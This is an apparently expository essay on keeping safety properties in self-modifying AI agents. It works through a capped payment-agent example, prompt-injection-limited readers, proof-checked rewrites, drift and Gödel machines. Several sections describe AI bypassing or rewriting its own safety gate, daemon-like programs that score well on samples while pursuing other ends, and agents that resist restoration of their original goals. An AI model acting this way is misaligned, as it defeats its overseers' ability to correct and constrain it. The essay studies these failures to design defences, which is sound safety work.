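L3M has a pattern for tasks that involve reading text that may be hostile. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports doesn't read web pages itself. Instead, a small program fetches the page and gives it to a fresh model with no permissions, along with one question, such as whether the page reports a fault in a particular component. The program reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and counts a timeout or any other reply as "unclear". Even if text on the page manipulates the model, it can only affect which of these three words the program returns. Each call therefore gives the page at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, provided the timing of the reply reveals nothing further. Eisenach and colleagues point out that this limits how far the page can steer the answer but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct.

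The number of bits measures how many outcomes the untrusted side can choose between, but not how bad those outcomes are. One wrong "yes" to installing a payment program may be enough to cause a payment of 5,000 units. A thousand such answers can also carry almost 200 bytes, enough for a short program if something on the other side combined them.

The invariant's safety depends on whether every possible answer leads to an acceptable action. The converted invoices meet this standard, even though they can carry far more than 1.6 bits, because the payment program stays within the limit for any input. A single "yes" that approves an installation does not meet it unless the gate also examines the program.

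### Searches that return a program with its own ends

The payment agent might search for a better invoice reader by generating thousands of programs in a sandbox and keeping the one that scores highest on past invoices. Even if the sandbox is secure, the chosen program may be unsafe, because it was selected only for its score. It could read every past invoice correctly and still do anything with the next one.

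Usually that would be an ordinary bug. Writers on AI safety also consider a worse case, in which the winner is what they call a daemon, a system that pursues some goal and does well on the samples because good scores get it installed. The standard precedent is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who have many other aims. Veedrac uses the same comparison.

The most extreme version of the worry concerns the universal prior, an idealised basis for prediction that considers every program able to reproduce the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Some fairly short programs simulate entire universes. If the inhabitants of one realised that somebody was basing decisions on these predictions, they could get the data right for as long as necessary and then distort a prediction that mattered to them. The prior would then be malign, meaning that agents with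 their own ends influence its predictions. No computer can fully carry out this method, and it is far from obvious that such universes would have much weight in the prior. For practical searches, the argument supports the more modest conclusion that a program's success on the data doesn't restrict what it does elsewhere. How often a real search would return anything like a daemon is an open question.

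A sound gate keeps payments below the limit whether the new program is clumsy or hostile, because its guarantee covers what the program can do, regardless of why. A gate that relies on sample invoices is much weaker against a daemon, which by definition does well on samples.

### Checking an answer without trusting its source

For some problems, a simple checker can verify an answer regardless of where it came from. Suppose 3,412 units left the account last month, and the agent needs to find which invoices add up to that amount. Finding them may take a long search, but checking a proposed list only requires adding it up. Any code can do the search, because the checker rejects a list with the wrong total.

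*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* applies this idea to an isolated AI system that its operators don't trust. The system may release only provably correct answers to formally specified questions, so it outputs either the answer fixed by the question or nothing. In the strictest version, a checker receives a mathematical proof, outputs one bit indicating whether the proof is correct, and discards the proof. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* explains that the method extends to every yes-or-no problem in the class NP, where a checker can quickly confirm a "yes" if given a suitable certificate, such as the list of invoices.

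The certificate is thrown away because several different lists may add up to 3,412, and code that can choose among them has some influence over whatever the agent does with the list. If the agent receives only one bit, the code no longer has that choice. The code can still withhold an answer it has found, and the checker cannot distinguish this from a problem that has no solution. A commenter on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* notes that an AI can cause trouble by declining to answer.

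The Arbital page also illustrates the drawback of such strictness. It is a dialogue in which one speaker keeps narrowing an AI's output to make it safe. She ends up with a system that can only send a verifier proofs of theorems chosen in advance. The verifier outputs a 0 or a 1 before thermite destroys it. The other speaker concedes that this might work but says it is useless to him, because he seldom knows in advance which theorem he needs. A system that could suggest theorems would be far more useful, but it would again have a rich output channel. A new payment program is also a rich output, so a gate has to examine all of it.

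A checker can also correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Rute (2025), in a message on the Lean community's chat forum, praises SafeVerify, a tool that takes the theorem from one file and the untrusted proof from another. It verifies the proof, checks which axioms it uses, and confirms that the second file has not changed the theorem's meaning. Rute still asks whether the theorem means what it seems to mean, since a definition may contain a bug or the notation may mislead the reader. For example, a valid proof that no payment exceeds 100 units does not cover refunds if the definition of a payment leaves them out.

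### No internal hard invariants

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues consider programs that can reconstruct their complete source from a description they carry. Such a program contains a kernel that runs it, an evaluator, a modifier, and room for anything else. At each stage it reads its own source, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified source, which runs next. It can modify any part of its source, including any invariants stored there. It can even replace the kernel by storing a new one as inactive data, redirecting the pointer that determines where execution starts, and then overwriting the old kernel.

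They derive a completeness theorem from these premises, that a finite sequence of modifications can turn any such program into any source code. Its corollary, which they call "no internal hard invariants", is that some sequence rewrites whatever part of the source encodes a safety invariant, and some sequence rewrites the evaluator that might have vetoed that change. They therefore call internal protection "soft" and ask for a boundary outside the program, such as a runtime, hardware or an institution.

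However, the theorem shows only that a suitable evaluator and modifier could lead to any source code, not where a given program will go with the ones it has. By the paper's definition of a step, the evaluator and modifier stored in a program determine its next version, so if the modifier returns the source unchanged, the program never changes. The proof reaches every possible source code by supplying different parts, first an evaluator that accepts everything with a modifier that works through all possible contents, and then a modifier that outputs the target. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they remark that a stricter evaluator restricts the paths a system actually takes, though not what is reachable in principle.

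The corollary applies to a payment agent whose gate is in writable memory, since some sequence of edits removes the gate. But in every such sequence, one edit is the first to break the invariant. If the gate also rejects changes to itself, it is still intact when that edit is attempted and blocks it. This protection can last forever if all writes go through the gate, although it is soft in the paper's sense.

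If an unchecked script can write to the gate, the condition this depends on no longer holds. The script can replace the evaluator with one that accepts everything, which is the same substitution the proof makes by hand. After that one write, the agent can follow paths that had existed only in principle.

The gate is an ordinary program, so it cannot by itself stop a write that doesn't call it. One solution is to check all code before it runs and reject any that could write around the gate. Another is to allow changes only through a few restricted instructions, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. If an agent also runs unchecked code, the corollary is right that it needs an outside boundary, such as an operating system or a processor beneath it that blocks writes that bypass the gate.

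Zhang and colleagues also claim that human and institutional oversight is currently the only natural boundary of this kind. That seems too strong, since they mention hardware and external runtimes in their own corollary, and the seL4 kernel and L3M both keep their protected data where the code they confine cannot write. People still decide where the boundary is. In L3M a human writes the first grant, and if that grant gives one agent access to both a company's private source code and any host on the internet, the runtime will enforce it as written.

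## How behaviour drifts after an unchecked step

Suppose the helper script replaced the gate with one that accepts anything. Nothing has to go wrong that day, because the payment program still has its cap. But over many later modifications, the agent's behaviour can drift, or gradually move away from the safety property.

### Why a broken gate tends to stay broken

A gate that accepts everything would also accept the original gate, but only if someone or something proposed the repair. The agent has no reason to propose it, because the component that should have reported a fault is the one that changed. A random edit is also unlikely to restore a sound gate, because there are far more ways to write an unsound gate than a sound one. Alternatively, the script may have installed an unsound gate that rejects all edits to itself, in which case the rule that protected the original gate now protects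 the bad one.

A revised gate may also allow changes that the old one excluded. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* therefore concludes that guarantees established for an old improvement mechanism need to be checked again once a revised mechanism selects the successors.

An agent with a broken gate still stays within the limit if it never rewrites its payment program again. How fast it drifts, and in which direction, depends on where its rewrites come from.

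### Where the changes come from

Some changes, such as those caused by bugs, hardware faults and careless edits, aren't aimed at any outcome. Many of them crash the payment program, which cannot cause an overpayment, but occasionally one removes the cap. A later edit could restore it, but that is less likely because a working cap needs the right instructions in the right place. Suppose each rewrite removes an existing cap with probability 0.01 and restores a missing one with probability 0.001. In the long run, the program has a cap only 0.001/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 9%, of the time. The figures are invented, but accidental changes are usually more likely to break things than repair them, so even aimless changes can move behaviour mostly in one direction.

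Other changes survive because they raise a score. If the score is the share of invoices that the agent pays in full at the first attempt, the cap lowers the score whenever a supplier asks for 130 units. Selection then tends to favour programs without a cap, although nothing in the agent aims at larger payments. A different score could lead selection to keep the cap, for instance one that deducts more points for one overpayment than it adds for a hundred correct payments.

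Errors can also build on each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that write new skills, test them and store them for reuse. If the tests are flawed, the agent stores skills that pass but fail in real use, and these influence the skills it writes next. The guide also warns that an agent may acquire abilities outside its intended scope, such as a customer service agent that writes itself a tool for sending bulk email.

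A script could also change the objective that guides the agent's plans, say from paying what the company owes to sending as much money as possible to one supplier. The cap then limits what the agent can achieve, so a capable agent will look for ways to remove it. One such edit can do more harm than hundreds of random ones, because the agent makes every later rewrite to serve the new objective.

### How long the invariant lasts

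Let dₙ be the probability that step n breaks the invariant, given that no earlier step has broken it. The chance that the invariant survives N steps is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − d_N).

The steps need not be independent, because each dₙ is already conditional on the earlier steps. If dₙ is 0.001 at every step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This chance falls below one half at step 693 and tends to zero as the agent keeps running.

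Suppose a sound gate checks 99% of the steps, and each unchecked step has a 5% chance of breaking the invariant. If exactly 10 of 1,000 steps are unchecked, the invariant's chance of surviving is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If instead each step has a 1% chance of being unchecked, the risk per step is 0.05% and the chance of survival is about 61%. The gate is very useful, since 1,000 unchecked steps would leave practically no chance of survival. All of the remaining risk comes from steps that bypass the gate, so making it stricter would not reduce that risk.

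The chance of survival can stay above zero if the risk per step falls fast enough. With dₙ = 0.01/n², the risks add up to about 0.016, and the chance that the invariant never fails is above 98%. In general, as long as no single step is certain to fail, the chance that the invariant never fails is above zero exactly when the sum of all the dₙ is finite. With dₙ = 0.01/n the sum is infinite, so the invariant eventually fails with probability one. Its chance of surviving the first million steps is still about 87%, and the owner of a payment agent may care only about a finite run like this.

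*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) defines bounded cumulative risk as a finite sum of per-step risks, and calls such a system almost surely safe over infinitely many steps. That is too strong if "safe" means the system never fails. In the example with a risk of 0.01/n² at step n, the invariant still has about a 1.6% chance of failing at some point.

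There is also little reason to expect the risk to fall like this when an agent writes a new script every day and runs it with the same permissions. With dₙ = 0.01/n², the risk at the hundredth step could be no more than one in a million. To achieve such a decline, the engineers would have to narrow the scripts' write sets over time or let the agent run fewer scripts. Selection and altered goals can even increase the risk, because they favour particular changes that undirected edits would seldom make.

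### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Omohundro gave a well-known reason to expect self-modifying agents to resist drift. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains why such a system would protect this function. An agent that loves books will not want to become one that burns them, because its future self would then work against what it values now. Even a subtle change of goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence, so it would study itself closely before modifying itself.

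Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that agents will preserve their utility functions. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. Storing a large utility function could take so many resources that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might also adopt a taste for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and reveal this to deter its enemies. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system may accept a change of goals if the alternative is worse. For example, a system that has become very poor might accept money to promote a marketer's products.

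Everitt and colleagues turned the main argument into a theorem. Since each action in their model also specifies the next policy, the agent must assign a value to each possible successor. They compare three kinds of agent that assign these values differently.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it does best by installing a function that always returns the highest value. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with the constant 1. After that, its utility no longer depends on how it plays, only on whether anyone changes the function back.

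An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions. Its choice of successor therefore doesn't affect its calculations. It has no incentive to damage itself, but may do so by accident.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts what each successor would do. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy acts just as well by the original utility function. Their proof is an induction like the one for the payment agent, with optimal action in place of the payment limit. Suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent considers a successor that would choose badly after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so installing this successor would lower expected utility.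 An optimal policy therefore never installs it.

The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows how each of its actions would modify it. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world must not depend on the modifications themselves, so the agent gets no reward or penalty merely for rewriting itself. The result holds only for the actions the agent actually takes, so a later policy may contain bad responses to situations that its own choices will never bring about. If the original utility function was wrong, the agent will reliably pursue the wrong goal.

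Running the helper script doesn't fit this model. In the theorem, the agent knows what its successor will do when it picks it, while an agent that runs an unexamined script doesn't know which program will be in memory afterwards. A realistic agent might still run the script if it expected the benefit to outweigh the risk. That could be sensible, but the safety property rules out taking the risk. Everitt and colleagues also consider only changes that the agent makes to its own utility function, not changes that others impose on it.

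If a script does alter a realistic agent's goal, the agent then judges every possible successor by the new utility function, so it has a reason to keep that function and to resist anyone who tries to restore the old one. Goal protection can therefore make an accidental change of goals permanent, as well as prevent one. Everitt and colleagues name resistance to modification as the main risk with realistic agents, and note that designers would also face it if they had specified the first utility function incorrectly.

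### Small errors in choosing a successor

No real agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that whether a nearly perfect agent is nearly as safe as a perfect one depends on what is imperfect. They use the model of Everitt and colleagues and let the agent receive a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent discounts future utility by a factor γ below 1 per step, so all future utility together is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99.

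Tětek and colleagues define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices lose it at most ε of the total value it could have expected. The other three kinds of agent optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or the wrong discount factor. They then ask how much an agent can lose, in the worst case, of the value still attainable at time t. Their formulas give the following values for γ = 0.99.

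| Imperfection | Size of the error | Worst-case bound on the loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | ε = 0.01 | 0.01 at step 1; 0.03 at step 101; 1.5 at step 501; 100 from step 918 |
| Wrong utility function | at most 0.01 in each step's utility | 2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | at most 0.01 in the probability of any next event | 99.5 at every step |
| Wrong discount factor | 0.98 instead of 0.99 | about 42 at every step |

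Only imperfect optimisation makes the loss grow, and the derivation is short. Suppose the policy that acts at time t will lose an expected δ from then on. Seen from the first step, this loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ, because it lies t − 1 steps in the future. The agent was an ε-optimiser at the start, so γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε. It follows that

δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

and δ can also never exceed 1/(1 − γ), since there is no more to lose. Dividing by γ once per step makes the bound grow exponentially. It grows faster when the agent cares less about the future. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the agent could lose everything after about 67 steps.

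Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this bound. At each step it can choose an action worth 1 or an action worth 0, and it then replaces its policy with the next one in a fixed sequence. With the numbers in the table, the first 917 policies choose the good action and all later ones choose the bad action. Starting this sequence loses only about 0.01 in value, because the first bad action is so far away. If the agent returned to the first policy at step 900, the first bad action would again be 917 steps away. Instead, it is running policy 900 by then, and only 18 good actions remain, including the one at that step. A fixed policy that stays within ε of the optimum in every situation cannot deteriorate like this, because it is never replaced.

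In this example, the agent's actions are perfect until they suddenly become worthless. Before that, the share of the remaining future that it is about to lose grows gradually. A test of its behaviour at step 900 would find nothing wrong, and only examining the policies it is going to install would reveal the problem.

Agents that optimise perfectly don't deteriorate in this way because they judge each successor by the same nearly correct knowledge and never install one they consider worse. Their losses don't grow, but they can be very large from the start. The bound for wrong beliefs in the table allows the agent to lose almost everything it could achieve, and Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is tight to within a factor of two.

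These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every imperfect optimiser will perform this badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it. The growing loss also matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does, since the loss as valued at the first step never exceeds ε. They think such a difference is likely, because designers may add discounting merely to make planning feasible. The result removes the assurance that a nearly rational agent will keep its goals, but it does not show how quickly a real agent would lose them.

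### When an agent recovers

Drift is not inevitable if something pulls the agent back. Let xₙ be the size of its deviation after step n, and suppose each step multiplies the old deviation by at most c and adds at most e. Then

xₙ ≤ cⁿx₀ + e(1 + c + c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹).

If c is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second never exceeds e/(1 − c). With c = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the deviation settles at no more than 0.1, however large it was at the start. If c is exactly 1, the initial deviation doesn't shrink, and 1,000 steps with the same e can add 10. If c is above 1, the deviation can grow exponentially. The worst case for an ε-optimiser has this form, with c = 1/γ.

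For the payment agent, the deviation could be the amount by which its effective limit exceeds the intended one. A settled deviation of 0.1 units would still violate the safety property if the intended limit were exactly 100. The engineers could aim for 99.9 instead, but this margin only helps once the deviation has settled. If a script raises the limit by 5,000, the agent may make several very large payments before the limit comes back down.

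*CENTRY* (2026), a probabilistic model for monitoring AI risk, extends the calculation to errors of varying size. V measures how far a system exceeds its safety budgets, and its expected value after a step is at most (1 − α)V + εₜ, where εₜ is the expected error at that step. If the expected errors add up to a finite total, V tends to zero with probability one, though the system may keep exceeding its budgets indefinitely by smaller and smaller amounts. *CENTRY* treats a finite total as plausible once a well-controlled learning process has settled, but not as typical of real systems that keep changing.

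Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, studied recovery from errors in groups of machines that each see only their neighbours' states. In the designs he knew, once an error had put the machines into an illegitimate state, they usually stayed in one for ever. He called a system self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves from any starting state, whatever the order of the moves. Every move from a legitimate state must also lead to a legitimate state. This second requirement is the step condition of an inductive proof, but an inductive proof does not guarantee that a system returns to a legitimate state after leaving one.

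One of his solutions places the machines in a ring. With three machines, each holds a 0, 1 or 2. The first may move when its number equals that of the third, and it then adds 1, going from 2 back to 0. Each of the others may move when its number differs from that of the machine before it, and it then copies that number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move, so the machines take turns. Suppose a fault leaves the numbers at 0, 1, 2. The second and third machines may now both move. If the second goes first, the numbers become 0, 0, 2, and if the third goes first, they become 0, 1, 1. Either way, only one machine may move next, so the ring has recovered without any machine detecting a fault.

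Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, applies a similar idea to an agent's goals. He expects guardrails and unchangeable components to fail in AI systems at or above the human level, partly because such a system could ask or bribe others to change them. Instead, he gives the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. If G(t) is the set of goals at time t and d measures the difference between two sets, the system should modify itself so that

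d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)),

with c below 1. Each change must be smaller than the one before. Goertzel expects random influences to keep the changes from vanishing altogether, so that the goals end up in a steady state of small fluctuations. He presents the mathematics as a sketch rather than a proof.

The inequality limits the size of successive changes, but not the distance from the original goals. With c = 0.9, a first change of size 1 can be followed by changes of almost 0.9, 0.81 and so on in the same direction, until the goals have moved by nearly 10. If an unchecked script has just altered the goals, the metagoal may help them settle near their altered form. To bring them back, the system would have to measure how far its current goals are from a trusted copy of the originals.

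### The correcting part has to survive

In Dijkstra's ring, faults may change the machines' numbers but not their rules. If a fault removed the second machine's rule for copying, it would keep its 0. The third machine would copy that 0, the first would move on to 1, and after that no machine could move. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics therefore require that the program code and the hardware remain unchanged, and point out that a single flipped bit can violate this requirement by making a machine stop running the algorithm. In *Code Stabilization*, Freiling and Ghosh study systems that also recover from damage to their own code, but only from "almost" arbitrary damage.

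The metagoal has the same weakness. Goertzel lists several reasons it might fail, including strong noise, rare catastrophes and a poor measure of difference between goals. Another is that self-modifications outside the metagoal's scope may gradually weaken its influence. In a more flexible version, the metagoal itself may change, as long as its own changes also shrink. But an unchecked script that can write to the metagoal can violate that condition, and if it deletes the metagoal, nothing makes later changes shrink.

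A safer corrector works from outside the code it corrects. *Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems* (Dolev and Yagel, 2008) describes one design that automatically reinstalls and restarts the whole operating system at intervals. Another reinstalls only the executable part and tests whether the variables still meet the system's specification. For the payment agent, a separate device could restore the payment program and the gate from saved copies every night, and also check the supplier list and the agent's notes.

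This would limit how long an altered gate can stay in place, but not how often scripts alter it. If the agent takes 100 steps a day and each has a 0.001 chance of breaking the invariant, the invariant will break on about 10% of days. The device and the timer that starts it must be out of every script's reach, because a script that cancelled the timer would leave the altered gate in place.

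## Requiring a proof before each rewrite: the Gödel machine

Restoring the payment agent from saved copies every night undoes bad rewrites after they happen. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine instead makes only rewrites that it has already proved worthwhile. While searching for these rewrites, it runs many programs that nobody has checked, much as the payment agent ran its helper script.

### The initial program and its axioms

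The machine starts with a program p(1) that divides its time between two parts. One part acts on the world and can be any problem-solving program the designers already have. For the payment agent, it would be the payment program. The other part searches for proofs.

Proofs need axioms, and p(1) contains six groups of them. Hardware axioms describe how the machine's memory changes from one cycle to the next. Reward axioms give the value of inputs and the cost of computations and actions, while environment axioms contain whatever the designers know about how the world responds. There are also standard rules for arithmetic and probability, and a description of the memory at the start, which includes p(1) itself. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. Finally, utility axioms define the goal, typically as

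u(s, Env) = E[Σ r(τ) | s, Env].

Here r(τ) is the reward in cycle τ, and s and Env are again the states of the machine and its environment. The sum runs from the current cycle to the expected end of the machine's life, so u is the machine's expected remaining reward.

### The theorem that must come first

A variable called *switchprog* holds a candidate program that may rewrite the machine's software if it runs. Another, *switchbit*, starts at 0, and setting it to 1 hands control to *switchprog*. Before that can happen, the machine must prove a target theorem:

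u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The sign ⊕ means that *switchbit* takes the value shown while the rest of the state stays the same. In words, handing control to *switchprog* at time t₁, in the near future, has higher utility than continuing the present program.

While the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching for other rewrites. Before switching, it must therefore prove that switching now is better than continuing that search, not just better than keeping the same code forever. From this Schmidhuber derives his global optimality theorem, which states that if the axioms are consistent, the machine switches only when switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. The switch is then optimal relative to the axioms and the existing search procedure, but there may be better programs whose value the machine cannot prove.

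The utility also counts all reward after the switch, including the effects of later rewrites. Schmidhuber says this stops a later rewrite from being destructive, because the proof for the first one must already take it into account. The payment agent's proof by induction instead deals with one step at a time.

### Unproved programs that search for proofs

The proof searcher runs programs called proof techniques, which build proofs as they run. Nobody has proved anything about these programs. Many will be useless, and a thorough search will eventually run some that would overwrite the whole machine if nothing prevented it.

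Proof techniques may read any part of the machine's state, including its inputs and the code of p(1). They may write freely only to a scratch area, which the searcher empties before each test. They can change the proof, *switchprog* or *switchbit* only through six special instructions.

| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| get-axiom | adds an axiom to the proof |
| apply-rule | applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and adds the result; stops the technique if the rule doesn't fit |
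| delete-theorem | removes a line to free memory |
| state2theorem | reads part of the state and adds a line recording what it contained at that time |
| set-switchprog | copies a program from the scratch area into *switchprog* |
| check | if the last line is a target theorem and there is still time before t₁, sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts *switchprog* |

Every line of the proof must follow from the axioms and from correct readings of the state. This condition is inductive because an empty proof satisfies it and all six instructions preserve it, whatever the proof techniques do. The instruction that needs the most care is state2theorem, because reading memory can change its contents. The instruction therefore tests for this first and adds nothing if the reading would be unreliable. A proof technique can fill *switchprog* with code that pays 5,000 units to anyone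 who asks, but only check can start that code, and it has no effect until check does so.

A technique also cannot prove the theorem for a good program and then put a bad one in its place, because the theorem concerns the state at t₁. In Schmidhuber's example, the technique first proves which program *switchprog* will contain at t₁, and then that running this program is better than carrying on.

The Gödel machine can run unproved code and remain sound because the rest of the machine relies only on theorems that the code derives through the six instructions. The helper script could run safely as a proof technique, though the searcher would erase its 400 converted invoices before the next test. The trusted base still includes the axioms, the hardware, the six instructions and the software that runs the techniques. If a bug let a technique write directly to the proof, the technique could insert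 a target theorem without deriving it.

### One rewrite of the payment program

Suppose the payment agent earns 1 unit of reward for each invoice it pays, and its program takes 10 cycles per invoice. The bank accepts at most one payment order every 5 cycles. A proof technique writes a program that needs 5 cycles per invoice, adds code to install it, and copies both into *switchprog*. Installation takes 1,000 cycles, during which the agent pays no invoices, and the agent will have 1,000,000 cycles left at t₁.

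The technique uses state2theorem to record the text of the old program, get-axiom to fetch the facts about the hardware, the rewards and the bank, and apply-rule to draw conclusions from them. If the agent switches, it earns (1,000,000 − 1,000)/5 = 199,800. The reward for carrying on is harder to calculate, because the search might find something better, but an upper limit is enough. If the technique can prove that no other rewrite could take effect for at least 5,000 cycles, carrying on earns at most 5,000/10 + 995,000/5 = 199,500. This is less than the reward for switching, so the target theorem follows and check starts *switchprog*.

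The same rewrite would not be worthwhile near the end of the agent's life. With R cycles left, (R − 1,000)/5 exceeds R/10 only if R is above 2,000. If the agent finds the proof later than that, it gains nothing by switching, even though the new program is twice as fast.

*Switchprog* determines what the successor inherits. If it replaces only the payment program, the successor keeps the axioms, the utility function, the proof searcher and the six instructions. But *switchprog* may overwrite all of these, and must preserve only the parts of memory that the hardware or the environment sets, such as the clock and the inputs. The machine may change its utility function if it can prove that the change is an improvement according to the old one. This requirement rules out switching to a function merely because it assigns huge rewards.

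A rewrite may also delete the proof searcher. In the example, the bank's limit leaves nothing to gain from a still faster program, so if searching reduces the agent's utility at all, a rewrite that also ends the search would be better. Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) includes "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher" among the globally optimal ones. The six instructions therefore protect the proof only until the first switch, and after that only if the successor keeps them.

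### Expected utility and the payment limit

The target theorem does not include the limit of 100 units. If programs without the limit earn more reward, as they would if the reward were a score for invoices paid in full, the machine may be able to prove that removing the limit is an improvement.

Penalizing overpayments helps, but the theorem still isn't a proof of safety. Suppose each overpayment reduces the reward by 1,000 units, and the faster program overpays on one invoice in 10,000. Its average reward per invoice is then 1 − 1,000/10,000 = 0.9, or about 180,000 over the rest of the agent's life. The old program, which never overpays, would earn 100,000. If the machine can prove that its search won't find anything better, it will switch, even though the expected number of overpayments is about 20.

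The designers could build the safety property into the utility function. Schmidhuber allows any formal utility function, including one that judges a program by its worst case. Under a worst-case function, if every history with a payment above 100 has utility −1 and every other history has utility 0 or more, a machine whose present course is safe cannot prove from true axioms that it should switch to a program that might overpay. Alternatively, the designers could have `check` require a proof of another theorem, that the successor satisfies the payment agent's invariant. Since the invariant also requires the successor to have a sound gate, this would block rewrites that weaken `check` itself.

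### When the axioms are wrong

Suppose the designers include an axiom that the bank refuses every order above 100. The machine can then prove that the cap wastes time and that removing it does no harm. The proof is valid, but if the bank accepts larger orders, the next misread invoice may lead to a payment of 5,000.

False axioms can do even more damage when the machine adds observations to them. For example, the hardware axioms may imply that a bit is 0 when a fault has set it to 1. Once state2theorem has recorded the 1, the proof can contain a contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including the target theorem for any *switchprog*. The global optimality theorem does not apply here, because it assumes consistent axioms. A proof from a contradiction may also be much shorter than a legitimate one, so a search that favours short programs might well find it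 first.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic machine should reason about its hardware probabilistically. An axiom that a particular bit is 0 with probability 0.999999 doesn't contradict an observation that it is 1. This avoids many contradictions, but a badly wrong probability can still justify a bad rewrite.

### Acting without a proof

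The machine runs its initial program until the first switch, and the design doesn't require a proof that this program is good. If the original payment program pays 5,000 on the first invoice, theorems about rewrites don't prevent it. The initial software restricts which parts of memory it can change, but its actions could still start a second agent on a rented server. A safety proof therefore has to cover the initial program and its actions separately.

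If the search never succeeds, the machine keeps running p(1), which is safe if p(1) is. Some useful rewrites have no proof, so the machine never makes them. Others have proofs that take far too long to find. Schmidhuber proposes a search that limits each proof technique's share of the total time to its assigned probability, which could be 2⁻ˡ for a technique of l bits. He shows that this search is as fast as the best technique up to a constant factor, but the factor can be enormous. For example, a 60-bit technique, shorter than eight characters of text, may need only one microsecond to run but not finish until the search has run for 2⁶⁰ microseconds, or more than 36,000 years.

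Designers can shorten the search by giving promising techniques a higher probability or adding useful theorems as axioms. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems these should be. He also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones, because the machine only has to prove which option is better, not calculate the utility of either. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and needs to reach a shop that closes at 8.30. It may be able to prove quickly that it should leave now, then work out the route later.

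### AIXItl and its validity proofs

Marcus Hutter's AIXItl also uses proofs to decide which programs to trust. AIXItl is based on AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with unlimited computing power, but it limits computing time and program length. In Schmidhuber's account, AIXItl does all its proving before it acts. It examines every proof up to a length L and looks for programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. A program qualifies if it predicts a lower bound on its own expected future reward and one of the proofs shows that this prediction is correct for every possible history. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the qualifying programs and takes the action of the one that predicts the highest bound.

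The proof rules out overrating but nothing else. A program that always gives itself the lowest possible rating qualifies, but AIXItl won't follow it if another rates itself higher. A payment program that regularly pays 5,000 also qualifies if it predicts its reward correctly. As with the Gödel machine, the proof concerns reward, and the payment limit matters only to the extent that it affects the reward.

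The proof searcher in AIXItl is fixed, so none of the programs it selects can replace it, and the agent finishes the proofs before it acts. But AIXItl needs an enormous amount of computation. Its set-up time is of the order of L·2ᴸ and its time per cycle t·2ˡ, so with programs of up to 100 bits it might have to run about 10³⁰ of them before each action. The Gödel machine can act immediately and can improve its own proof searcher, but it has no checker that is certain to remain in place. It could also use AIXItl as the part of its initial program that acts on the world.

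### Towards an implementation

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) worked on implementing the design in software. Steunebrink later told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, that he considered one technical problem solved, which was how to let a program inspect and modify itself at any time. His system, Sleight, runs programs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and divides their work into tiny blocks. Between any two blocks, a program can pause to examine or change its own code. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to do so.

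Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that a process in Sleight, a platform for experiments with self-modifying code, could easily cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine. However, any process could also modify any other, so unless further restricted, the part that acts on the world could alter the proof searcher without proving anything. A Gödel machine built on Sleight would still need to restrict writes as the six instructions do.

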